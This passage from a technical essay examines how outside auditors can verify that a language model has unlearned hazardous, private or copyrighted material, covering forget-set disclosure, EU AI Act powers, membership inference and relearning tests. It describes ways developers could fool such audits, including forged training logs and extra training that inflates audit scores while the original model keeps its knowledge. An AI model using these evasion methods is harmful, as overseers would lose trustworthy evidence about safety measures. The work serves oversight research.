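Terms like SecureBio's leave a record of who has the data, but they don't stop anyone from copying it. An audit agreement needs at least two more clauses, one on when the auditor deletes the papers and one on what they may publish. Without a publication clause, an auditor might find that the forget set omits a topic and have no right to say so. Carter and Butchello describe other arrangements in biology that auditors could borrow from. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept terms of use. Microsoft and the biosecurity group IBBIS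 set up tiered access to the data and tools from a study of weaknesses in how DNA orders are screened.

A forget set of personal data contains exactly the records that people wanted erased. Sending it to an auditor means another organization holds them, and the list of people who asked for deletion may itself be sensitive. The simplest solution is for the auditor to get the records from those people instead. A patient who wants her medical history removed can give the auditor a copy or run the audit herself, and the developer then only has to confirm that its forget set covers those records.

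Sharing copyrighted text makes another copy of it, which may be what the rights holder objects to. Here too the auditor can get the text from its owner, and the developer may not even need the original for its forget set. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to unlearn Harry Potter from Llama 3, with either excerpts from the novels or model-written text about them. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about the books fell from 75.6 percent to 36.8 percent with the excerpts and to 26.2 percent with the generated text. The excerpts also lowered scores on general tests by an average of 34 percent, compared with 2 percent for the generated text. However, the questions tested knowledge of the story, so the results don't show whether generated text would stop a model from reciting the novels word for word.

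### Could a language model write the forget set anyway?

If anyone can have a chatbot write an equally good forget set for dangerous knowledge, the developer gains little by keeping its own secret. Zhu and colleagues tested roughly this by giving GPT-4o-mini only the name of a field and having it write textbook chapters. The table compares the results with those from the WMDP papers, for two models and three unlearning methods. RR and ELM, like RMU, train on a forget set and a retain set. The figures are percentages of WMDP biology questions answered correctly, and guessing would score 25.

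| Model and method | Before | Expert-chosen papers | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B, RR | 67.5 | 28.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 67.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, RR | 71.0 | 29.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 71.0 | 56.7 | 45.0 |

On Mistral, the generated text worked nearly as well as the papers. On Llama 3, it did much worse than the papers with RMU and better with ELM. It also damaged general ability more than the papers did in four of the six cases. The comparison somewhat favors the papers, because experts wrote the test questions from them. The reply is somewhat persuasive, and a developer can't claim that a set of published papers on a well-known field is irreplaceable.

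But a text that works well for unlearning may not be useful to someone who wants to misuse it. RMU only needs text that produces the activations associated with a subject, and that text doesn't have to explain how to do anything. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick out the words in the WMDP papers that mattered most for biosecurity. RMU worked about as well on those words alone as on the full papers, even though a list of technical terms doesn't explain how to do laboratory work. The table therefore can't show that the generated chapters are as hazardous as the papers.

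The reply also fails for material that no public model has learned. A chatbot can't reproduce a laboratory's unpublished results from the name of a field. It also can't reliably reproduce expert judgments about which published details are dangerous, such as those behind the 122 questions that Li and colleagues withheld. The reply doesn't apply to private records either.

Generated forget sets can be hazardous. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) proposes having the target model write its own forget set, including a stage of adversarial prompts meant to bring out high-risk knowledge. If this works on a model that knows something dangerous, the forget set will contain that knowledge. A developer that used this method would have a stronger case for keeping its forget set secret than one that used published papers.

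If the forget set contains only published papers, the hazard justifies terms like SecureBio's but not refusing a named auditor altogether. If it contains unpublished work or hazardous text generated by the model, a query service or supervised reading on the developer's premises makes more sense.

### What a partly masked set tells an auditor

A developer might offer the forget set with some of the words blacked out. Wang and colleagues studied how such gaps affect unlearning by masking a random share of the tokens in every WMDP text, running RMU on the masked texts, and then testing the model on the ordinary questions. The model, Zephyr-7B, scored 63.9 percent before unlearning, 32.3 percent after training on the clean texts, and 33.8 percent after training on texts with 30 percent of the tokens masked. The two unlearned versions failed on mostly the same questions, with an overlap of more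 than 93 percent. Unlearning got noticeably worse when more than 30 percent of the tokens were masked.

These results are about unlearning, not auditing, but they suggest a use for a masked set. An auditor who also has the original model can repeat the unlearning with the masked texts and should get a score close to the developer's. If the auditor's score is much higher, that would be a reason to ask what else the developer did.

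A masked set also shows coverage better than a small sample, because every text is still there. The auditor could see that a news report is about the breakup of Challenger even if the number of seconds is masked. Wang and colleagues removed words from texts, so their result doesn't mean that an auditor can do without 30 percent of the texts, since leaving out whole texts can remove a small topic completely.

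But random masking gives little protection. With 30 percent of tokens masked, a detail that fits in one token survives in a text 70 percent of the time. If three texts contain it, the chance that at least one copy survives is 97 percent. A developer worried about misuse would do better to have an expert black out the dangerous details. The study doesn't show how well unlearning would work on such a set, and the expert might remove the words that RMU depends on.

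### Questions to the model can leak data too

An auditor who receives no documents can still learn private information from the model's answers. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) studied a developer who may carry out only part of the unlearning, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about other people's records. The auditor sees only the model's output probabilities. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an auditor who can detect incomplete unlearning can also tell better than chance whether certain other records were in the training data.

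Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the auditor passes a model with incomplete unlearning, and $\alpha'$ the probability that they fail a model with complete unlearning. Let $\beta$ be the auditor's advantage over guessing when they try to tell whether a record $z$ is in the training data that was not up for deletion. Apart from error terms that shrink as the training set grows,

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')$$

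For an audit no better than a coin toss, $\alpha+\alpha'=1$ and the bound allows zero leakage. For a perfect audit, both errors are zero and $\beta$ is at least $\kappa$ or 1, whichever is smaller. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the record and on the deleted data $F$:

$$\kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\|g_z\|}{\|G_F\|}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the unlearning update that the developer carried out, $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the record, and $G_F$ is the sum of the gradients on the deleted data. $\rho$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, measures how closely the two gradients line up, and the lengths take the curvature of the loss into account. When the gradients line up, the record and the deleted data affect the same outputs, so a question that reveals unfinished unlearning also reveals the record. The leakage factor rises as $\eta$ approaches 1 because the auditor then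 needs more sensitive questions to detect what the developer left undone.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The training loss is convex in the model's parameters, so there is a single best setting. This is true of simple models such as regularized logistic regression, but not of language models.
- The auditor knows the deleted data and can draw similar data to train comparison models.
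- The auditor chooses questions without reference to the record they are curious about. Tang and colleagues argue that avoiding the leak by design would require knowing the other records already.
- The answers contain some random noise.

In tests with logistic regression, most records were barely exposed, but a few were much more exposed. When the deleted data made up no more than a tenth of the training set, $\kappa$ was at least about 0.2 for the worst-affected record. With both error rates at 5 percent, this gives an advantage of at least 0.18, so the auditor is right about 59 percent of the time instead of 50. Tang and colleagues advise reading the bound as proof that some leakage exists, not as an estimate of its size. They saw the same trade-off in neural networks trained on shopping records and small images, but did not prove it for those cases. They did not test language models.

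Leaking what was in the training data matters a lot for medical records but hardly matters for a claim about virology, since few people would mind an auditor learning that a published paper was included. Adding noise to the answers doesn't fix this, because the auditor can cancel it out by asking more questions, and limiting the questions weakens the audit. An auditor of a privacy claim therefore needs a confidentiality agreement even if the developer provides only access to the model.

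### What developers have disclosed and what regulators can demand

Academic teams, including Li and colleagues, have published or shared their forget sets and filters. Commercial developers have been less open. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some companies reported filtering their training data for safety, but none described its methods or how much data it had removed. None of the works named in this section describes a commercial developer showing an outside evaluator its forget set or filter. This may have happened under a confidentiality agreement, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that it has not.

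The European Union's AI Office can now legally do more than ask a developer for information. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

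Article 91 of the Act gives the Commission the power to make such requests. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act requires, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The European Commission's *Article 91* page explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

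This wording doesn't mention forget sets, but it is probably broad enough to cover them in some cases. A European Commission guide explains that providers of models that pose systemic risks must assess and mitigate those risks. If a provider relies on unlearning as its safeguard against biological misuse, the Commission could reasonably argue that it needs the forget set to judge whether the safeguard works. The argument is much weaker for a model whose provider doesn't claim unlearning as a safeguard.

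Article 92 covers tests of the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an API (a connection for software) or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The page does not list training data. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026. They also cover how the Commission chooses experts and protects confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules would let the Commission demand access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Experts with the weights could run relearning tests, which would make the forget set less essential. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that fines can reach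 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but this is unlikely to help an auditor much. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but providers need only describe some private datasets in general terms. A general description won't show whether a forget set covers a particular fact.

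Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers. An auditor working for a customer or for the developer has only the access their contract provides, so they should settle the form of disclosure before agreeing to judge the claim.

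## Testing a model with the developer's forget and retain sets

If the developer hands over both sets in full, along with the unlearned model and a copy of the original, the auditor can turn the texts into questions, compare the forgotten facts with facts the model never saw, and retrain the model on part of the forget set to see whether the rest comes back. These tests are much less useful if the developer used other sets for the unlearning, so the auditor has to check that first.

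### Whether the developer used these sets

A developer might disclose the wrong sets because it trained on a thin collection and wants to show a fuller one, or because it trained on the questions of a public benchmark and wants to hide that.

To check the developer's account, the auditor can run the developer's code on the original model, using the disclosed sets and the same random seed, and compare the result with the released model. A large difference means that the account is wrong or incomplete. A match is weaker evidence than it looks, because different datasets can produce the same model, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

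Their argument starts from a single training step. The algorithm takes a small batch of $b$ examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters $\mathbf{w}_t$ by a step of size $\eta$:

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}_t, x_i)$$

Only the average affects the parameters, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer can therefore try to hide an example by searching for a batch without it that gives almost the same step, and putting that batch in the training log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If a friend asks for a brick back, a builder who is good with paint can keep it and pretend it came from somebody else.

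A detailed log doesn't settle the matter. An auditor with a log of every batch and every intermediate model would recompute each step and accept it if

$$d\big(\mathbf{w}_{t+1},\, g(\mathbf{w}_t, x_t)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the update rule, $x_t$ the logged batch, $d$ a distance between models and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. The tolerance has to be above zero because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, and a forged batch only has to land within it. The developer also has the true log, so it needs to replace only the steps it wants to hide. Thudi and colleagues found such replacements for standard models and datasets. They conclude that a developer can prove at most that it ran a particular algorithm, and they suggest verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a given program.

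They consider a developer who pretends that an example was never in the training data, but the same reasoning applies to a forget set, because methods such as RMU also take steps on small batches. A forger might also have few steps to replace, since Zhu and colleagues' RMU runs took at most 100. Repeating the run is still worthwhile because it catches honest mistakes and careless lies, and forgery takes deliberate work. An auditor can make forgery harder by collecting hashes of both sets before the unlearning starts, so that the developer has to plan it in advance.

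### Looking for traces of the forget set in the model

Another approach is to look for marks left by the unlearning. In the Stanford study *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn a single question and its answer. They then gave an attacker five candidate questions, without answers, and asked which one the model had unlearned. The peer-reviewed version is *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* by Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025). The table shows how often the attacker's first guess was right.

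| What the attacker used | Right first time (%) |
|---|---|
| A random guess | 20 |
| The model's answers, as judged by GPT-4 | 23 |
| The unlearned model's loss on each question | 20 |
| The change in loss from the original model | 49 |
| The size of the gradient, averaged over all layers | 41 |
| The size of the gradient outside the adapters | 33 |
| The gradient in the adapters relative to the rest | 99 |

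In this study, everything the unlearning had changed was in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. Mou and colleagues think unlearning raises the loss sharply around the forgotten question but hardly at all around its neighbors, which makes the gradient unusually steep near the forgotten question. The best attack picked the right question from 1,000 candidates 98 percent of the time. Without a short list, it searched 2,878 questions topic by topic and found the right one for 27 of 30 models.

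The 99 percent figure probably won't carry over to most audits. The attack requires access to the weights, and the adapters must still be separate from the rest of the model. Mou and colleagues didn't test unlearning that changes all the weights, and the 33 percent in the table may be a better guide to what an auditor would get there. Most of their unlearning runs also repeated one question 600 times, whereas an RMU run may use each paper once or never. Forget sets of up to 20 questions raised the attack's confidence, but those sets are still tiny next to a collection of virology papers. The attack also only ranks the candidates it is given, so it can confirm that a disclosed text left a trace but can't find an undisclosed text that nobody thought to try.

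Auditors who have both models can use the change in loss without looking at any gradients. Gulati and Wunder retrained small models without certain records and then tried to tell the deleted records from the retained ones. The change in loss, which took 0.067 seconds per record to compute, ranked a deleted record above a retained one more than 99 percent of the time. That sounds decisive, but it depends on how rare deletions are. If a detector catches a share $t$ of the deleted records and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, and deleted records make up a share $\pi$ of the total, then the share of flags that are correct is

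$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If there were one deleted record for every 100 retained, only 49 percent of the flags from a detector with $t = 0.97$ and $f = 0.01$ would be correct. Gulati and Wunder project between 37 and 79 percent for their two best detectors at this ratio. These figures come from exact retraining, and an approximate method may leave a fainter or messier trace.

Ordinary maintenance can also raise a model's loss on the forget set. When Gulati and Wunder trained a model on 200 new records and deleted nothing, the loss rose by up to 13 percent of the rise that retraining caused. An auditor should therefore measure the change in loss on three groups of texts: the disclosed forget and retain sets, and similar texts that belong to neither. If the loss rose no more on the forget set than on the texts in neither set, the developer needs to explain why.

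### Turning the texts into questions

Once the auditor is reasonably satisfied that the sets are genuine, the texts have to become questions. Writing them by hand for thousands of pages would take too long. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, built a program called HANKER to do it automatically. A later version, which Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Chaos to Clarity*, has the name LUCID. It works in three steps:

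1. A language model trained to extract facts reads both sets and writes each fact as a triple, which consists of two things and the relation between them. An example is (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School).
2. The program deletes every triple from the forget set that also occurs in the retain set. If both sets mention that Challenger took off from Florida, the model is allowed to know this, and a question about it would count a correct answer as a failure.
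3. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives each remaining triple along with the passage it came from, and writes up to five questions. Each must have one correct answer that a reader could find in the passage.

Jiang and colleagues applied the program to MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. They also checked the output by reading 100 passages from each collection.

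| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts left after step 2 | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions written | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Share of extracted facts that were accurate | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Share of reference answers that matched the text | 0.91 | 0.84 |

About a third of the facts in each forget set also appeared in the retain set. A News model unlearned by gradient ascent gave the forbidden answer to 10.5 percent of the questions when these shared facts were included and 5.3 percent when they were removed. An auditor who has only the forget set can't make this correction, which is a good reason to ask for the retain set too.

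Two in five of the facts extracted from the novels were wrong. The questions are more accurate than the facts because DeepSeek-V3 is also given the passage, but a 0.84 match means that about 18,000 of the Books questions probably have a wrong reference answer. A model that retains the correct answer to one of these questions will usually appear to have lost it.

Step 2 also misses facts that the two sets express differently, because it looks only for identical triples. And the questions can ask about facts that aren't in the triple. In the example that Jiang and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 to imitate, the triple links Lent to the Greek Orthodox Church, but one of the sample questions asks how long Lent lasts. Nobody has checked whether the retain set contains that fact. An auditor could fix this by turning each finished question and answer back into a triple and running step 2 again.

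HANKER lets the auditor measure how much of the forget set a test covers. Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered if a MUSE question mentioned both of the things it links, which is a generous standard. By this measure, MUSE's questions covered 7.1 percent of the Books facts and 0.8 percent of the News facts. Of the 2,922 Books facts covered, 2,449 were also in the retain set. However, HANKER can't write a question about a fact that the forget set leaves out, so a test that covers the whole set may still cover the removal target poorly.

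### Reading failure counts as rates

Jiang and colleagues report failures as counts, which makes the new questions look more sensitive than they are. Before unlearning, the News model answered 4,688 HANKER questions correctly and 33 MUSE questions, a 142-fold difference. But HANKER has about 700 times as many questions, and the model answered only 6.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 33 percent for MUSE.

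The next table gives rates for Books. An answer counts as an exact match if it contains every word of the reference answer, and as a match in meaning if a second model judges that it agrees with the reference. NPO (negative preference optimization) is an unlearning method that treats the forbidden answers as examples of bad output. The MUSE columns assume 100 questions, the number Jiang and colleagues give.

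| Model | MUSE, exact (%) | MUSE, meaning (%) | HANKER, exact (%) | HANKER, meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25 | 15 | 4.2 | 34.3 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs on the retain set held steady | 6 | 7 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| NPO, outputs on the retain set held steady | 4 | 8 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0 | 34 | 1.3 | 16.2 |
| Task vector | 25 | 15 | 4.2 | 34.2 |

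For NPO with retain training, MUSE found no exact matches and HANKER found 1,435 among 111,855 questions. It is tempting to say that HANKER exposed a failure that MUSE had missed. A standard piece of statistics called the rule of three is useful here. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

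$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures on 100 questions are compatible with any failure rate up to about 3 percent, so MUSE's result doesn't conflict with HANKER's 1.3 percent. A model with a true rate of 1.3 percent would get through 100 questions without a failure 27 percent of the time. MUSE has too few questions to detect a rate this low reliably. An auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 questions with no failures.

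The rule assumes that the questions are a random sample of what the auditor cares about. The two sets clearly differ, since the original model got 25 percent of MUSE's questions exactly right but only 4.2 percent of HANKER's. HANKER also has about four questions per fact, so its 111,855 questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions would.

The model got only 4.2 percent exactly right before unlearning, so a drop to 1.3 percent means this NPO run removed about 70 percent of what the test could detect. When answers were judged by meaning, it removed about 53 percent, and the other methods removed much less. The task vector method, which subtracts the effect of training on the forget set from the model's weights, did almost nothing.

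The MUSE figures for matches in meaning are odd. For NPO with retain training, they rose from 15 to 34, while exact matches on the same questions fell to zero. HANKER's matches in meaning fell by half. The auditor should read the answers before drawing any conclusion from a result like this, because the automatic judge may be accepting answers that a person would reject.

### Comparing forgotten facts with facts the model never saw

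Test questions measure how often a model still gives the forbidden answer, but not how a model that had never learned the facts would do. To address this, Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, invent facts of the same type that no model has seen. If unlearning worked, the model should assign about the same probability to the forgotten facts as to the invented ones.

Let $\mathrm{NLL}_C(i)$ be the loss of the unlearned model $C$ on fact $i$, which is high when the fact surprises the model. Let $M_0$ be a copy of the model from before it learned the facts to be forgotten. For every forgotten and every invented fact, Yang and Yeung compute

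$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{NLL}_C(i) - \mathrm{NLL}_{M_0}(i)$$

Subtracting the loss of $M_0$ corrects for facts that are harder to predict than others. Scoring both groups with the same unlearned model keeps general damage from being mistaken for forgetting, because such damage worsens the scores of both groups. The comparison uses held-out probes because a model can fail on the trained wordings and still have the knowledge.

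They then rank all the $\Delta_i$ from lowest to highest. If the forgotten facts crowd together at the low end, the model still finds them less surprising than it should, and it fails. The test has a limit that is easy to overlook. Suppose there are $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ invented ones. If the model has truly forgotten, every way of distributing the forgotten facts among the ranks is equally likely, and there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ ways. Only one of them puts all the forgotten facts at the bottom, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is

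$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

An auditor who tests $K$ unlearned models at once has to demand stronger evidence from each, or chance alone will produce failures. With the correction that Yang and Yeung use, the strongest result must have a p-value of at most $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. No model can fail, however much it remembers, unless

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

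With 20 models and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 400. Four forgotten facts and four invented ones give $\binom{8}{4} = 70$, which is too few. Using 16 invented facts instead gives $\binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845$, though eight would have been enough. When Yang and Yeung ran both versions on 820 unlearned models, the version with four invented facts rejected none, and the version with 16 rejected 498.

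An auditor judging a single model needs $\binom{m+n}{m}$ to be only 20, which three facts of each kind provide. This number makes a rejection possible, but it doesn't make one likely when the remaining knowledge is faint. Each additional invented fact takes only a few more runs of the model, so there is little reason to stop at the minimum.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model passes whenever the evidence against it is too weak, even if it doesn't behave like a model that never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung retrained some models several times without the forgotten facts and treated the variation between these runs, 0.93 units of loss, as too small to matter. Of the 322 models that passed the test, only 28 percent could be shown to be within this distance of a model that never learned the facts. The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't flag facts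 that look too forgotten. Yang and Yeung exploited this by taking 45 models that retained all the facts and lowering the scores of the forbidden answers by a fixed amount. The rank test passed 28 of these models, and 12 also passed an extended version that required the scores to be close to those of a retrained model.

The method needs a suitable $M_0$, and an auditor will often not have one. Yang and Yeung taught small models the facts in a separate round of training, so they had copies from before that round. Nobody is likely to have a usable copy of a chatbot from before it was first trained on text about Challenger.

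The test also needs facts that the model can't work out from what it is allowed to keep. In TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the answers are so predictable in style that even a model retrained without them had a loss of about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for newly invented questions. The test rejected every unlearned model, and would have rejected them however good the unlearning was. The year of the Challenger disaster could cause the same problem, because a model that knows when shuttle flights stopped and resumed can guess it.

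### Retraining on part of the forget set

Yang and Yeung point out that a model with suppressed answers would relearn them almost at once. In a simple relearning test, the auditor retrains the model on the forgotten facts and checks whether it then answers correctly. But the retraining may have taught it the answers, so the auditor has to judge whether the model learned suspiciously fast, and there is no reliable standard for that.

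Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by splitting the forget set at random. They retrain the unlearned model on one part, $T$, and test it on the other, $V$. The retraining doesn't include the facts in $V$, so if the model can now answer questions about them, the knowledge was still in the weights after unlearning. This works because unlearning usually suppresses all the forgotten facts in the same way, and undoing the suppression for some tends to undo it for the rest.

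The facts in $T$ must not imply those in $V$. Deeb and Roger define removal with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning would look no different if the true answer had been 1949. If $T$ contained a statement that the organization turned 50 in 1998, retraining would put the answer back, and the auditor would blame the unlearning for knowledge that the test had supplied.

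The 25 Challenger facts don't suit this test. The clock times of liftoff and breakup imply the 73 seconds, so these facts would all have to be in the same part, and a fifth of the set is only five facts. A large field such as virology works better, but the published WMDP questions would need changes first. Deeb and Roger found that some of them rely on the same piece of information and others test skills, so they made a version with less overlap.

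They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Apart from the WMDP questions, they used the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and made-up birthdays. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the model couldn't pass or fail on format alone. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

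The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too. When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent, the recovery rate for knowledge from the main phase of training was at least 88 percent, which means most of that knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. This was true of every method tested, including RMU.

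A model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, so the recovery rate would stay above zero even after complete removal. On questions with four options, guessing scores about 25 percent. If the original model scores 65 percent, complete removal would therefore give a recovery rate of about 25/65, or 38 percent. The auditor should report the raw accuracies as well. With 157 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points.

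A high rate is strong evidence that the unlearning failed, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it succeeded, because a different kind of retraining might have recovered the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also had to teach the model the made-up birthdays in an extra round of training, and their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust for such facts than for knowledge from the main phase of training. Studies that rely on invented facts, as Yang and Yeung's does, may therefore make unlearning look better than it would on a real forget set.

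### Other audits that need a known or chosen forget set

In 2026, researchers proposed several further audits that work only if the auditor knows exactly which texts the developer tried to remove. One measures how differently unlearning affected the two sets. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compare the probability that the original model and the unlearned model give to each answer $\mathbf{y}$ to a question $\mathbf{x}$:

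$$G(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of tokens in the answer, and each probability is conditional on the question and the earlier tokens. The audit score is the chance that a random item from the forget set has a larger gap than a random item from the retain set. A score of 1 means the gap separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all.

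A high score shows that somebody changed the model's behavior specifically on the forget set. It doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, as Tiwary and colleagues demonstrate with their own method. They train the model further until the gap on the forget set is large. On TOFU, this raised the score for gradient ascent from 0.62 to 1. The system they propose to deploy gets a nearly perfect audit score, even though the original model, with all its knowledge intact, still drafts every answer. The unlearned model only helps to decide which drafts to discard. A dishonest developer could also use the extra training to create a gap on a set that it had never used for unlearning, so the score can't establish that a disclosed set is genuine.

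A model can get a low score even if it no longer knows the forbidden material. RMU scored 0.53 on the MUSE books because it had badly damaged the model's performance on both sets. Gulati and Wunder found a similar problem with the test that counts a score near 0.5 as forgetting. On one dataset, four of seven gradient-ascent settings passed it, but all four had made the model much worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep. They therefore also require a model to pass checks on targeted change and general ability, and none of the approximate methods they tested passed them all.

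Other auditors look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. They divide what the original model's activations reveal about this into two parts:

$$I(Y; B) = I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

$Y$ indicates whether the text is in the forget set, and $B$ is the original model's activations. Goel and colleagues count the unique part as removed because it is missing from the unlearned model, and the shared part as residual knowledge because it is present in both models. They found that forget-set texts remained easy to identify after every major unlearning method they tried, and that models with more shared information were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

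This audit measures whether a model can recognize the forget set, which may be different from knowing its contents. If the forget set consists of reports about Challenger and the other texts are about cooking, any working language model will separate them, even one with no knowledge of the accident. The auditor would have to run the same classifiers on a model trained without the forget set, or at least choose comparison texts on the same subject. A low result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the estimate of the shared part is a lower bound.

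In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), the auditor chooses the forget set. The auditor divides candidate data into batches and secretly picks half of them at random. The developer's algorithm unlearns the chosen batches after the model has been trained on them. The auditor then uses a program to guess, from the finished model alone, which batches were used in training. The program may skip uncertain cases. After many runs, the auditor counts the correct guesses. If unlearning worked perfectly, about half of the guesses would be correct.

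The count gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$, a measure of how far the unlearned model can differ from one that never saw the data. For any test result $S$, an algorithm with parameter $\varepsilon$ guarantees that

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S]$$

and the same with the two models swapped. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely for one model as for the other. At $\varepsilon = 50$, the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the guarantee is empty. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the audit on a collection of small images and on the text of Shakespeare. Algorithms with a mathematical guarantee had very low limits, consistent with their claims. For methods without one, such as gradient ascent on the forget set, the limits often exceeded 50.

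This comes close to what Thudi and colleagues asked for, since it tests the developer's algorithm and doesn't depend on which data the developer says it used. But it gives little evidence about a particular model the developer has already released, and the developer has to repeat training and unlearning many times. For a large language model, that would be practical only if the data in question were added in a short round of fine-tuning.

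## Why results on the developer's own sets can mislead

An unlearning method trains on the forget set, so a low score on that set shows only that the training worked there. An auditor who tests only with the developer's sets can miss knowledge that other questions would reveal.

### How a score can fall while the fact stays

Suppose a forget set includes the question of how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart, and training makes the answer "73" unlikely. The training may have weakened whatever connects the accident with that number, which would affect every question that relies on the connection. Or it may have changed only the model's response to that wording of the question, or to the name "Challenger". The forget loss can fall equally in both cases. The retain loss may even be lower for the narrow change, because it disturbs less of what the model should keep.

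For gradient ascent, the approximation that Kim and colleagues used for separate facts also applies to separate wordings of one fact. Training a model to forget one wording makes it forget a paraphrase only to the extent that its answers to both depend on the same parameters, and the training doesn't ensure that they do.

A score can also mislead about a question the model was trained to forget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a question about the language in which an invented author writes. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the overlap between the model's reply and that answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the correct language, "English". Both scores depend on the whole reference sentence, so the one word that matters has little effect on them.

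Even a model with perfect scores may retain some of the knowledge. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one class of pictures and compared unlearned classifiers with them. A classifier unlearned with a method called SCRUB matched the retrained ones, with 0 percent accuracy on the removed class and 99 percent on the rest. But its internal representations of the removed pictures had a similarity of only 0.52 to those of the retrained classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for another retrained classifier and 0.58 for the original, which had learned the class. A low similarity doesn't prove that knowledge remained, since scrambling the representations would also lower it. Yong and colleagues also report that the mismatch went along with faster relearning of the removed class, which is better evidence of remaining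 knowledge.

### The same facts in new wordings

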